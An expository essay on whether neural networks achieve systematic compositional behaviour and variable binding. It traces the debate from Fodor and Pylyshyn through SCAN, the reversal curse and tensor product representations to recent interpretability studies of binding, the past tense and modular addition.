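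Niklasson and van Gelder gave the network some help with *s*. They argued that nobody could use a new word such as "zork" without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb, so they used a separate network to generate a code for *s* from the information that it was a proposition. This seems fair, because a child at the zoo also knows that an otter is a thing. But the network did not have to learn that *s* was a proposition, which is most of what makes *s* interchangeable with *p*.

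They also examined the hidden activity of a smaller version of the network. It separated "or" formulas from "if" formulas, and formulas with *s* lay between those with *p* and those with *q*. This partly explains the behaviour, because the new formulas fell in a region the network had already learned to handle. Niklasson and van Gelder declared the challenge "unambiguously met", although they had not tested formulas more complex than those in training. In *On being systematically connectionist*, published the same year, they wrote that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded this in print.

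### SCAN and its successors

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the recurrent networks of the day on a larger scale. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. When the test commands were chosen at random, the best networks got 99.8% right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 21% right. In the hardest version, the networks learned "jump" only by itself, though they saw other verbs in many combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice", the best network got about 1% right.

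In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) suspect that the random version tests only weak systematicity. Even after Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of the training commands, each test command without an "and" still appeared in training about eight times on average. The version with the isolated verb is meant to test strong systematicity, though without sentences inside sentences. But a good score would not show how a network had succeeded, because other researchers soon found simple tricks that worked on SCAN without structured representations.

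A low score can also mislead. In COGS, a 2020 test, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. When researchers changed how the formulas were written without changing what they meant, the same networks did much better on new sentence structures. The notation must have caused some of the original failures.

### Learning from puzzles

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported a positive result in *Nature* and said that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a transformer on 100,000 small puzzles, each in its own made-up language. Four words stood for coloured discs and three for operations such as "repeat three times". The meanings changed from puzzle to puzzle, so the network could not memorise a vocabulary. It received a few worked examples and a question as one string, and had to produce the right row of discs. In the main test, one colour word appeared in the examples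 only by itself, and the question combined it with operations. People got about 81% of these questions right without such training. Lake and Baroni described the best-scoring version of the network as "perfectly systematic".

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that in 179 of the 200 validation puzzles, the same combination of operations had already occurred in training under different words. When they retested a version of the network, it still got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right on its three worst puzzles. In one of them, it treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times". The only example of that word also contained the word for "three times".

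Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the "perfectly systematic" version. They kept Lake and Baroni's test languages and examples and changed only the question. An example is "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour the examples show only by itself. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red. "Blue thrice" means three blues, and "after" means that the phrase following it comes first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red.

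The network had passed Lake and Baroni's own test on the same sentence with "blue" in place of "red", but the answer there is six blue discs, so an error in their order would not have shown. On the version with red, the network gave the intended answer for 46% of the possible pairings of words with colours. Neither the order of the examples nor the choice of colour should have mattered, but accuracy rose to 64% when Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples. With the examples in their original order, it was 62% when the isolated colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

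They also tried 100 randomly generated questions, each with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 of them right every time, 24 some of the time and 25 none of the time.

Goodale and Mascarenhas's last experiment tested repetition. All the operations in training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc any number of times from two to eight, although it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn a word for repeating a disc nine times, or once, which means leaving the disc as it is. It failed even when the examples contained the answer and it only had to copy it. They then trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs, and it could not reliably repeat a disc four times.

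That last failure is the most telling, because a system with one rule for "repeat *n* times" would not be expected to fail at four. The network seems to have learned a separate operation for each number. This is an inference from behaviour, as Goodale and Mascarenhas did not examine the network's internal states. They also did not test people on the new questions, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. Their conclusion that current networks without special built-in constraints do not behave systematically is very broad, and it is based mostly on one small transformer trained on one family of puzzles.

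They also complain that Lake and Baroni never explained why their training should guarantee systematic behaviour, so even perfect scores would not have answered the original challenge.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a different kind of gap in large language models. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Real facts showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the reverse questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

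The reversal curse resembles a failure of systematicity, though not quite the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Their question was whether someone who understands "John loves the girl" will also understand "the girl loves John", which is a different claim. The reversal curse concerns a single fact stated in either direction. When the prompt itself contained the statement, the models could answer in both directions, so they evidently understood both forms. But they could not retrieve a fact from their weights in the opposite direction to the one in which they had learned it. People have similar trouble reciting the alphabet backwards. Finding out what a model has learned therefore means asking in both directions.

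Boshi Wang and Huan Sun offered a structural explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They argued that a transformer represents a person differently when the name is a subject in the input than when the name is the answer to be produced, so what it learns in one role does not carry over to the other. They also blamed entanglement, in which learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about others. The mismatch between roles closely resembles the problem of "John as agent" and "John as patient". Wang and Sun then built a network that predicts internal representations instead of words, and it learned to reverse facts without seeing reversed copies in training. This result supports their explanation, though the new design changed several things at once.

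### Scores and structure in large models

Goodale and Mascarenhas also cite Lake and Baroni's finding that GPT-4 got only 58% on their puzzles. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its score is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The best of those can solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, and it is hard to see how anything like a phrase book could do that. Their behaviour must be systematic to a considerable degree.

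It is much harder to say which of Hadley's levels large models reach, because his scale compares the test with the training data. Vegner and colleagues point out that researchers mostly do not know what is in a large model's training data. A sentence that looks new may contain only words in positions where they also appeared in training. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

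They also think researchers should back up test scores by looking at a model's internal representations, and they describe two experiments that show why. In one, a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan became excellent at predicting the next turn. But the map implied by its predictions included streets that do not exist, and when the researchers forced it to take a detour, it produced far fewer valid routes.

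The other experiment had the opposite result. A transformer learned a task that combined several hidden variables, and the researchers could read the values of those variables from its activations. But the transformer did not use this information when the variables occurred in new combinations, and it got the answers wrong. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded values as its input.

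## Binding: how a network records who did what to whom

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so anyone who understands both has to keep track of which person fills which role, which researchers call binding. Binding was the most concrete part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks, because they could name pairs of thoughts that the kind of network they had in mind would confuse.

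### Two couples and six features

Hinton and other connectionists had suggested features with the role built in, such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object", which are enough to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this fails once there are two relations. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on six features: John and Bill as subjects, loves, hates, and Mary and Sally as objects. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six, because "Mary as object" doesn't indicate whether someone loves her or hates her.

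More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would keep the two thoughts apart, but a network would need an enormous number of them. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, the original scheme needs 2,100 features. The specific scheme needs 100 million, one for every sentence of the form "John loves Mary". Longer sentences would require far more. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even features this specific would not separate "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". The remaining option was to give each feature internal parts, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that anyone who did so had accepted the classical view.

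John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, made a related complaint in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft commentary on Smolensky's 1988 paper. He wrote that the networks he had seen suffered from a "unary or even propositional fixation". A unary predicate describes one thing at a time, as in "this room contains a stove". Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues had built a network that classified rooms from facts of this kind. It could not recognise a butler's pantry by its position between kitchen and dining room, because its inputs described only one room. McCarthy suspected that handling the pantry would require an entirely different network.

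McCarthy's second example was about NETtalk. Someone who reads English can learn in a moment that the letter Q in Chinese names sounds like "ch", and can then read such names aloud. McCarthy thought it obvious that people do not do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections, and he asked how a network could do it. Today's language models can pick up such a fact from their prompt, so they must hold the pairing of Q with "ch" somewhere in their activations.

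### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's answer to the binding problem was the tensor product representation, which he set out in full in 1990. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that he accepted much of the challenge, including that systematicity takes far more ingenuity to achieve in a network than in a symbolic system.

In his scheme, each role and each filler (the thing that occupies a role) is a vector. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role binds the two and gives a grid of products. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

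Suppose John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 0), and the patient role is (0.6, 0.8). Without the verb, the grids are:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John × agent | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary × patient | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sum, "John loves Mary" | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Sum, "Mary loves John" | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The two sentences now have different representations. We can find the agent by multiplying the two numbers in each row by the two numbers of a readout vector and adding the results. If the readout vector is the agent role itself, (1, 0), the grid for "John loves Mary" gives (2.6, 2.8) instead of John's (2, 1). This is John plus 0.6 of Mary, because the overlap between the two roles is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The overlap causes the same sort of interference as features in superposition.

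A better readout vector is (1, −0.75). Its overlap with the agent role is 1, and its overlap with the patient role is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The top row now gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and the bottom row gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, which is John's vector, (2, 1). The vector (0, 1.25) recovers Mary in the same way. Exact readout is possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so role vectors with two numbers allow exact readout for at most two roles.

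Adding Bill as another agent and Sally as another patient would bring back the confusion Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the total would be the same no matter which man was paired with which woman. Smolensky's scheme avoids this by letting a whole grid serve as a filler. The grid for "John loves Mary" goes into a "first clause" role, and the grid for "Bill hates Sally" goes into a "second clause" role.

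Nesting makes the representation grow quickly. If a filler has *n* numbers and a role has *m*, a structure with *d* levels needs *n* × *m*ᵈ numbers. If *n* is 100 and *m* is 3, a simple clause needs 300 numbers, a clause within a clause needs 900, and ten levels need almost six million.

A cheaper method keeps the vector at a fixed length. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe several versions of it. Each role has its own matrix, and the pair (*x*, *y*) becomes

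*r* = *Ax* + *By*,

which generally differs from the vector for (*y*, *x*). The result is no longer than *x* and can itself go into another pair, but errors in reading it grow as it holds more items. Attention in a transformer does something similar, because a head takes a vector from another position, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

### Whether the parts are really there

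In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product are not real parts. Whenever a classical machine writes down "John loves Mary", it also writes down "John". But the grid for "John loves Mary" contains only 2.6, 0.8, 2.8 and 2.4, and John's (2, 1) does not appear. An observer can calculate that John is one of the components, but infinitely many other pairs of grids add up to the same four numbers. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that these components cannot cause anything, because they are not there, and so cannot explain why a mind treats related thoughts alike.

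Smolensky largely conceded the point about causes. He held that the activity of the units and the weights between them cause everything the network does, but that the components still explain it. One fixed set of weights can turn the grid for any active sentence into the grid for its passive, and nobody could explain why this works for every pair of names without mentioning fillers and roles.

Neither side had an experiment that could settle the matter, but interventions now provide one. If "John as agent" is a real component of a network's state, subtracting it and adding "Bill as agent" should make the network act as if Bill loved Mary. Suppose Bill is (0, 3). The swap changes the grid to 0.6, 0.8, 4.8 and 2.4. The agent readout now gives Bill, and the patient readout still gives Mary. An arbitrary split of the same four numbers would not predict this result.

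A successful swap undermines Fodor and McLaughlin's inference that a component with no place of its own can have no effects. It does not make John a constituent in their sense, because they require constituents to be physically present. A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason, as parasite features show, so the test is most convincing when researchers predict its result on new examples.

### Following a variable through a program

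In 2019 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked for tensor products in recurrent networks that nobody had designed to have them. The networks learned to compress a short sequence of digits into one vector and then reproduce it. The researchers approximated each vector with a sum of filler-role products and gave that sum to the second half of the network. If the roles were well chosen, the network still produced the right digits nearly every time. The researchers had less success with networks that encoded English sentences, where a sum that ignored word order worked almost as well as one that included it.

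Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on a task that requires binding. Each 17-line program contains assignments such as *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, and its last line asks for the value of one variable. If that variable is *z*, the answer is 8, which takes three steps to find. Other programs take up to four. Irrelevant assignments fill the remaining lines. The trained model answered correctly on more than 99.9% of new programs.

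To trace how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit, ran the altered program, and copied one internal state at a time into the original run. In the early layers, the answer changed only when they copied the state at the digit. In later layers, they had to copy the state at *b* in the second assignment, then at *q* in the third, and finally at the query to change the answer. The value moves along the chain from earlier to later layers, and one attention head moves it in two of the steps.

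They also found that the model keeps digits and variable names in different parts of the residual stream. Ten directions were enough to identify the digits and 26 to identify the names. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. For something a network learned by itself, these two sets of directions are very close to Smolensky's separable components.

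But the model does not process all programs the same way. Early in training it learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%. It still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, the model usually sends it straight to the end of the program, and it follows the chain only when the shortcut would fail. In four-step programs, Wu and colleagues could not trace the value past the second step, so their account of the mechanism is incomplete for the longest chains.

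### Abstract rules

A program names its variables, but people can also learn patterns whose variables have no names. After seeing "lamp fork lamp" and "tree coin tree", most people would continue "road milk" with "road". The pattern is ABA, where A and B can be any words. Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to argue that human minds process symbols.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly completes 95% of ABA and ABB patterns made from random words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces this ability to three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers compare the words within an example and mark each one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use those marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in later layers then retrieve the word that the predicted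 letter stands for in the current example.

The main evidence came from pairs of prompts such as "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but "lamp" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the output of the early heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that fit the rule of the prompt it was copied from. Removing the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas removing the least important heads from the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

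Yang and colleagues think these results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network had to develop symbol-like processing that nobody had built in. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which concerns one model and one simple task. The marks are also imperfect symbols because they carry traces of the particular words they stand for, whereas a strictly classical A would be the same whether it stood for "lamp" or "tree".

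It was unclear whether such mechanisms come from the transformer's design or from its training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB. They averaged the network's states over many examples of each pattern, then subtracted one average from the network's state and added the other, as one might replace "John as agent" with "Bill as agent". The flip rate is how often this change made the network give exactly the answer for the other rule.

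| What varied in training | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Almost 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Words that always fill the same role | About 0% if all do | 98% if none do |

In the last comparison, networks got nearly every ordinary test question right even when every word always filled the same role. They could do this by storing which words were As and which were Bs. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. A network could therefore score well without any symbol-like mechanism.

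Changing the architecture made little difference. A plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that nothing in a network's design guarantees this kind of structure. But data that was varied enough produced it in every design Li and Webb tried, which supports the idea that training can make systematic behaviour a default. Their networks developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama, and they applied the rule in a different way. It is unknown how the network without attention produces the behaviour.

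### Looking up who loves what

Language models also have to bind things in ordinary text. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how they do this, using short passages about where people live. The models seemed to add one vector, which the researchers called a binding ID, to their representations of the first person and that person's country, and a different one to those of the second pair. Wu and colleagues report that Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and Llama model and could transplant them from one task to another.

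Like a cloakroom ticket, a binding ID shows only that two things belong together. Unlike one of Smolensky's roles, it does not specify an agent or a patient. If John and Mary share one ID and Bill and Sally share another, the model can tell the couples apart. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes how later researchers came to see these IDs as numbers that record a pair's place in the list.

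This turned out to be incomplete. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of people and what they love. In one small example, the model reads two texts.

| Place in the list | Original text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The original question is what Tim loves, and the source question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the end of the source question into the original run, just before the model looked up its answer. If that state encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it is a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". All three answers occurred in tests of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

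The model needs a pointer because attention only gives it access to earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", it processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so its state at "Tim" can't record what he loves. To work out who loves tea, it first has to use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim". To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the model's state from a source text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the state from one layer later, after the lookup.

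In a list of 20 pairs, place alone determined the answer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for pairs at the beginning and end. For pairs in the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring pairs. A formula that combined all three methods matched the model's predicted probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only place scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. When the researchers spread the pairs over 10,000 tokens of filler, lookup by name became weaker and place became even less precise. This may help explain why language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts.

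A person or object can also stand in several relations at once, as when a table was designed in one country and made in another. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B arrange such facts roughly like a spreadsheet. One direction in the middle layers encodes which object a fact concerns, and another encodes which relation. Shifting a country's internal state from one cell to another changed which question the model answered with that country. Disturbing the states along these directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. Directions that worked for one subject, such as cities, often did poorly on another until the researchers added a correction. The researchers tested the mechanism only on machine-written text.

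### Two facts on one word

A transformer can often avoid Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem by keeping different facts at different positions in the text. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote sentences that make this hard: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to link the word "food" both to Alice, who prepares it, and to Bob, who consumes it. A model that stores only one of the two links can score 75% by guessing the other.

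Qwen3-32B scored little better than chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, often got the answers wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. So models with hundreds of billions of parameters did show the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly got the answers right, but nobody has shown how they do it.

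Bogdan and Lindsey also examined the internal activations of Qwen3-32B as it read descriptions of a series of characters. At the words about Bob, probes could recover both his traits and those of Alice, the previous character. The model stored the two sets of traits along almost unrelated directions, so it represented "the current character is tall" quite differently from "the previous character is tall".

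They then altered the information about the previous character. This changed the model's answer when they asked who came after Alice, but had practically no effect when they asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice's traits can be recovered from the words about Bob in both cases, but they influence only the first answer. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection is therefore correct for the second question but not the first.

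### What a list of features leaves out

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's state as a sum of features, which is very nearly the kind of description Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a network simply added its vectors for the two animals, the sum would be the same with the capybara on top. A network that does record the difference must do so by some other means, and a list of the features "duck", "capybara" and "perched on" may not show which animal is on top. Similarly, a list containing "user", "developer" and "deceive" would not show who is deceiving whom.

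Wattenberg and Viégas suggested two ways binding could mislead someone who relies on a dictionary. If a network stores the previous word's features by multiplying them by a matrix, an autoencoder will probably find two directions for each concept, one for the current word and one for the previous word. They called these duplicates echo features. The dictionary would list both without showing that they are related, and they could have different effects. A direction that detects toxic text well might record that the previous word was toxic, while the next word depends mainly on the current one. Changing that direction would then do little to make the text less toxic. They were speculating in 2024, but the two sets of directions that Bogdan and Lindsey found for the same traits look very much like echoes.

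The opposite danger is that a dictionary hides something the network uses, which Wattenberg and Viégas called dark matter. A binding ID means only that one thing goes with another. The passages that activate it could be about countries, drinks or furniture, so someone trying to label it from those passages would find no common subject and might well discard it as noise.

Some researchers have tried to recover the missing relations with separate tools. In 2024 Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt built propositional probes, which find the people and attributes that a model is representing and use its binding vectors to pair them up, producing a set of statements rather than a list of features. Dai and colleagues used their spreadsheet-like directions for the same purpose. They tested passages in which, for example, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada and the person in Canada is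 female. Their method identified which person was female or male with 0.95 accuracy when the answer fitted the stereotype and 0.94 when it did not, which was better than the average they cite for the earlier probes.

Researchers have to train these tools on examples where they already know the people, attributes and pairings. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because they can find features that nobody thought to look for, but neither method does that for relations.

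## Rules as approximate descriptions of a network

Researchers can often state a rule that a network seems to follow. For instance, Wu and colleagues' transformer finds a variable's value by following a chain of assignments. Such a rule might be a program that the network runs, or it might only summarise what thousands of small numerical operations usually add up to. A rule that is only a summary can fail to predict the network's output in cases where a program would not.

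### Smolensky's claim about levels

Smolensky distinguished a conceptual level of description, which uses the ideas that people consciously apply to a task, such as "verb", "suffix" or "voltage", from a subconceptual level, which uses the activations of units and the equations that govern them. His subconceptual level hypothesis holds that intuitive processing can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only at the lower level. A description in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, merely qualitative, or accurate only under some idealisation.

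His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. The exact laws of a network govern single units.
2. Concepts correspond to patterns over many units, so these laws do not mention concepts.
3. An analyst therefore has to calculate how the patterns affect one another, and can usually do so only approximately.

The rival view is that a network that follows a rule is just hardware for a symbolic program, and that the program describes its behaviour exactly. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), pointed out that nobody would call a program an "approximate" description of a computer and a description of its chips the exact one. Both descriptions are exact at their own level. Smolensky agreed that the two views are incompatible, and wrote that his research programme would have suffered a "genuine defeat" if good networks turned out merely to implement symbolic programs.

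In a commentary printed with his paper, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine objected that two descriptions at different levels need not conflict. They thought the real disagreement was about whether the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour respond to the structure of expressions or are purely numerical.

Smolensky's example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. It contained no statement of Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. Many of its units each encoded one permitted combination of changes, and the network updated its units hundreds of times before settling on an answer. If the problem was well posed and time was unlimited, its answers were certain to satisfy the law, and it reached its main decisions in essentially the same order as a rule-based program.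 It satisfied as many of the constraints as it could when the information was contradictory, and became less reliable when it had too little time.

Ohm's law describes this network exactly under ideal conditions and approximately elsewhere. But the designers had built in the knowledge, and the third step of the argument covers only what analysts can usually do. A particular network could still have an exact rule, and whether it does has to be settled case by case, by looking at its errors and internal states.

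### A network that learned the past tense

English-speaking children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they memorise a few verbs, discover the rule "add -ed", apply it too widely and finally learn the exceptions. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985) proposed an explanation without a stored rule. It compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule although it comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, with no statement of the rule in the wax.

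They first showed the idea in a toy network with eight input and eight output units. In each input pattern, one of units 1 to 3 is on, along with one of units 4 to 6 and either unit 7 or unit 8. The output should keep the first two and swap 7 with 8. The pattern 1, 4 and 7 is the only exception among the 18 patterns, and it stays the same, as "hit" does in the past tense.

Rumelhart and McClelland began by training the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it soon got about 90% of the output units right. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds it was treating the exception as regular, and after 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500 it was nearly always right. By then, the weights into output unit 7 gave these totals:

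| Inputs that are on | Total input to output unit 7 | Unit 7 should be |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 (the exception) | 71 + 70 − 92 = 49 | On |
| 1, 5, 7 | 71 − 28 − 92 = −49 | Off |
| 2, 4, 7 | −28 + 70 − 92 = −50 | Off |
| 2, 5, 7 | −28 − 28 − 92 = −148 | Off |

Inputs 1 and 4 together can overcome the negative weight from input 7, but neither can alone. No weight stores the rule or the exception. Each unit switches on with a probability that depends on its total, and a total of 49 gives the right result about 96% of the time, so even here the rule is slightly inexact.

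The full model had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units. It learned ten common verbs first, eight of them irregular, and then 410 more, most of them regular. Its performance on the irregular verbs dipped and then recovered, as children's does. Rumelhart and McClelland then tested it on 72 regular verbs that were not in its training set. The correct form was the only strong response for 48 verbs and one of several strong responses for another 12. For six verbs all the strong responses were wrong, and for the last six there was no strong response. They stressed that the right answer was among the candidates for 60 verbs, while Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures.

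### "Membled" and "toureder"

Some of the errors were unlike anything people say. The model's responses included "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "typeded" for "type". Rumelhart and McClelland noted that young children in a well-known experiment had given regular past tenses for only 51% of the invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children's ability, and that children in any case become adults who can form the past tense of "mail".

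They traced many of the faults to the way the model represented words. Its units could not record the order of sounds directly, so Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word as a set of overlapping three-sound pieces. "Strip" became "#st", "str", "tri", "rip" and "ip#", where # marks the edge of the word. (The units stood for combinations of finer sound features, which eased some of the problems but did not remove them.) "Slit" and "silt" share no pieces in this code, although such swaps are common in the history of languages, as when "brid" became "bird". The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight, and both yield the same set of pieces. The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to leave it unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversal.

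A symbolic account of the regular past tense needs only one suffix, "d", and two general rules of English pronunciation. One rule turns the "d" into a "t" sound after consonants like the "p" in "ripped", and the other inserts a vowel after "t" or "d", as in "patted". Similar adjustments produce the three sounds of the plural in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses". The network learned the three past endings as facts about the past tense alone, so it would have had to learn the pattern again for plurals.

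The network also had no variable that could stand for an arbitrary verb stem. A rule that adds "d" to a stem works for every verb, whatever it sounds like, but the network depended on resemblances to the verbs it had learned. Pinker and Prince thought this was why it produced no past tense for "jump" or "pump".

Given Smolensky's hypothesis, we would expect a network to make these errors, and Pinker and Prince objected that people do not make them. Their evidence counts against the model as a theory of people, but it doesn't show that a network can't have an exact rule. In a letter about the paper, Pinker and Prince denied ever having claimed that such networks could not in principle learn the past-tense rule.

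They had also objected that performance dipped because many regular verbs were suddenly added to the training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman largely fixed this problem in 1993, though Gary Marcus complained in 1995 that the mix of verbs in their training still changed. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear which side had won.

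Better networks removed the worst errors. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2018 that a recurrent network, which read and wrote words one sound at a time, correctly formed the past tense of about 99% of regular verbs it had not seen. A network could reach that score by following a rule or by approximating one very closely. Arithmetic allows a sharper test because everyone agrees on the rule and researchers can look for it inside the network.

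### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out its method in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a rotation of 55 steps followed by one of 71 ends at the point for 13, so the network doesn't need to divide and take a remainder.

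In more detail, the network represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the size of each step. It combines the two inputs using the school formula

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the cosine of zero is 1.

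With one circle, the right answer, 13, scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. If *k* is 1, 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998. A second circle with *k* = 42 gives 12 and 14 a score of −0.69. Across both circles, 13 totals 2 and the next-highest answers, 5 and 21, each total 1.89. The lead has grown from less than 0.002 to 0.11, and further circles can widen it. Networks of this kind used between three and eight circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

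Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of such cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and they confirmed the method by removing parts of the network. The other 5% has little effect on the answer, because only the highest score matters. Both 1988 views are partly right about this network. It computes modular addition essentially without error, as a program would, but the trigonometric description only closely approximates its activations.

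The rule also doesn't determine which method a network uses. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a variant that they named the "pizza", to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock network multiplies parts of the two representations to add their angles, while a pizza network adds the two arrows. The sum of two equally long arrows points halfway between them, which is enough to work out the total, but it almost vanishes when they point in nearly opposite directions, so other circles have to compensate. One network can contain both clocks and pizzas.

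Other network designs can learn the same method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the circular method in a recurrent network, and its interventions on the weights showed that it depended on these frequencies. But two groups that studied networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) disagreed about the method, and the later group refuted the earlier group's claim to have found a universal algorithm.

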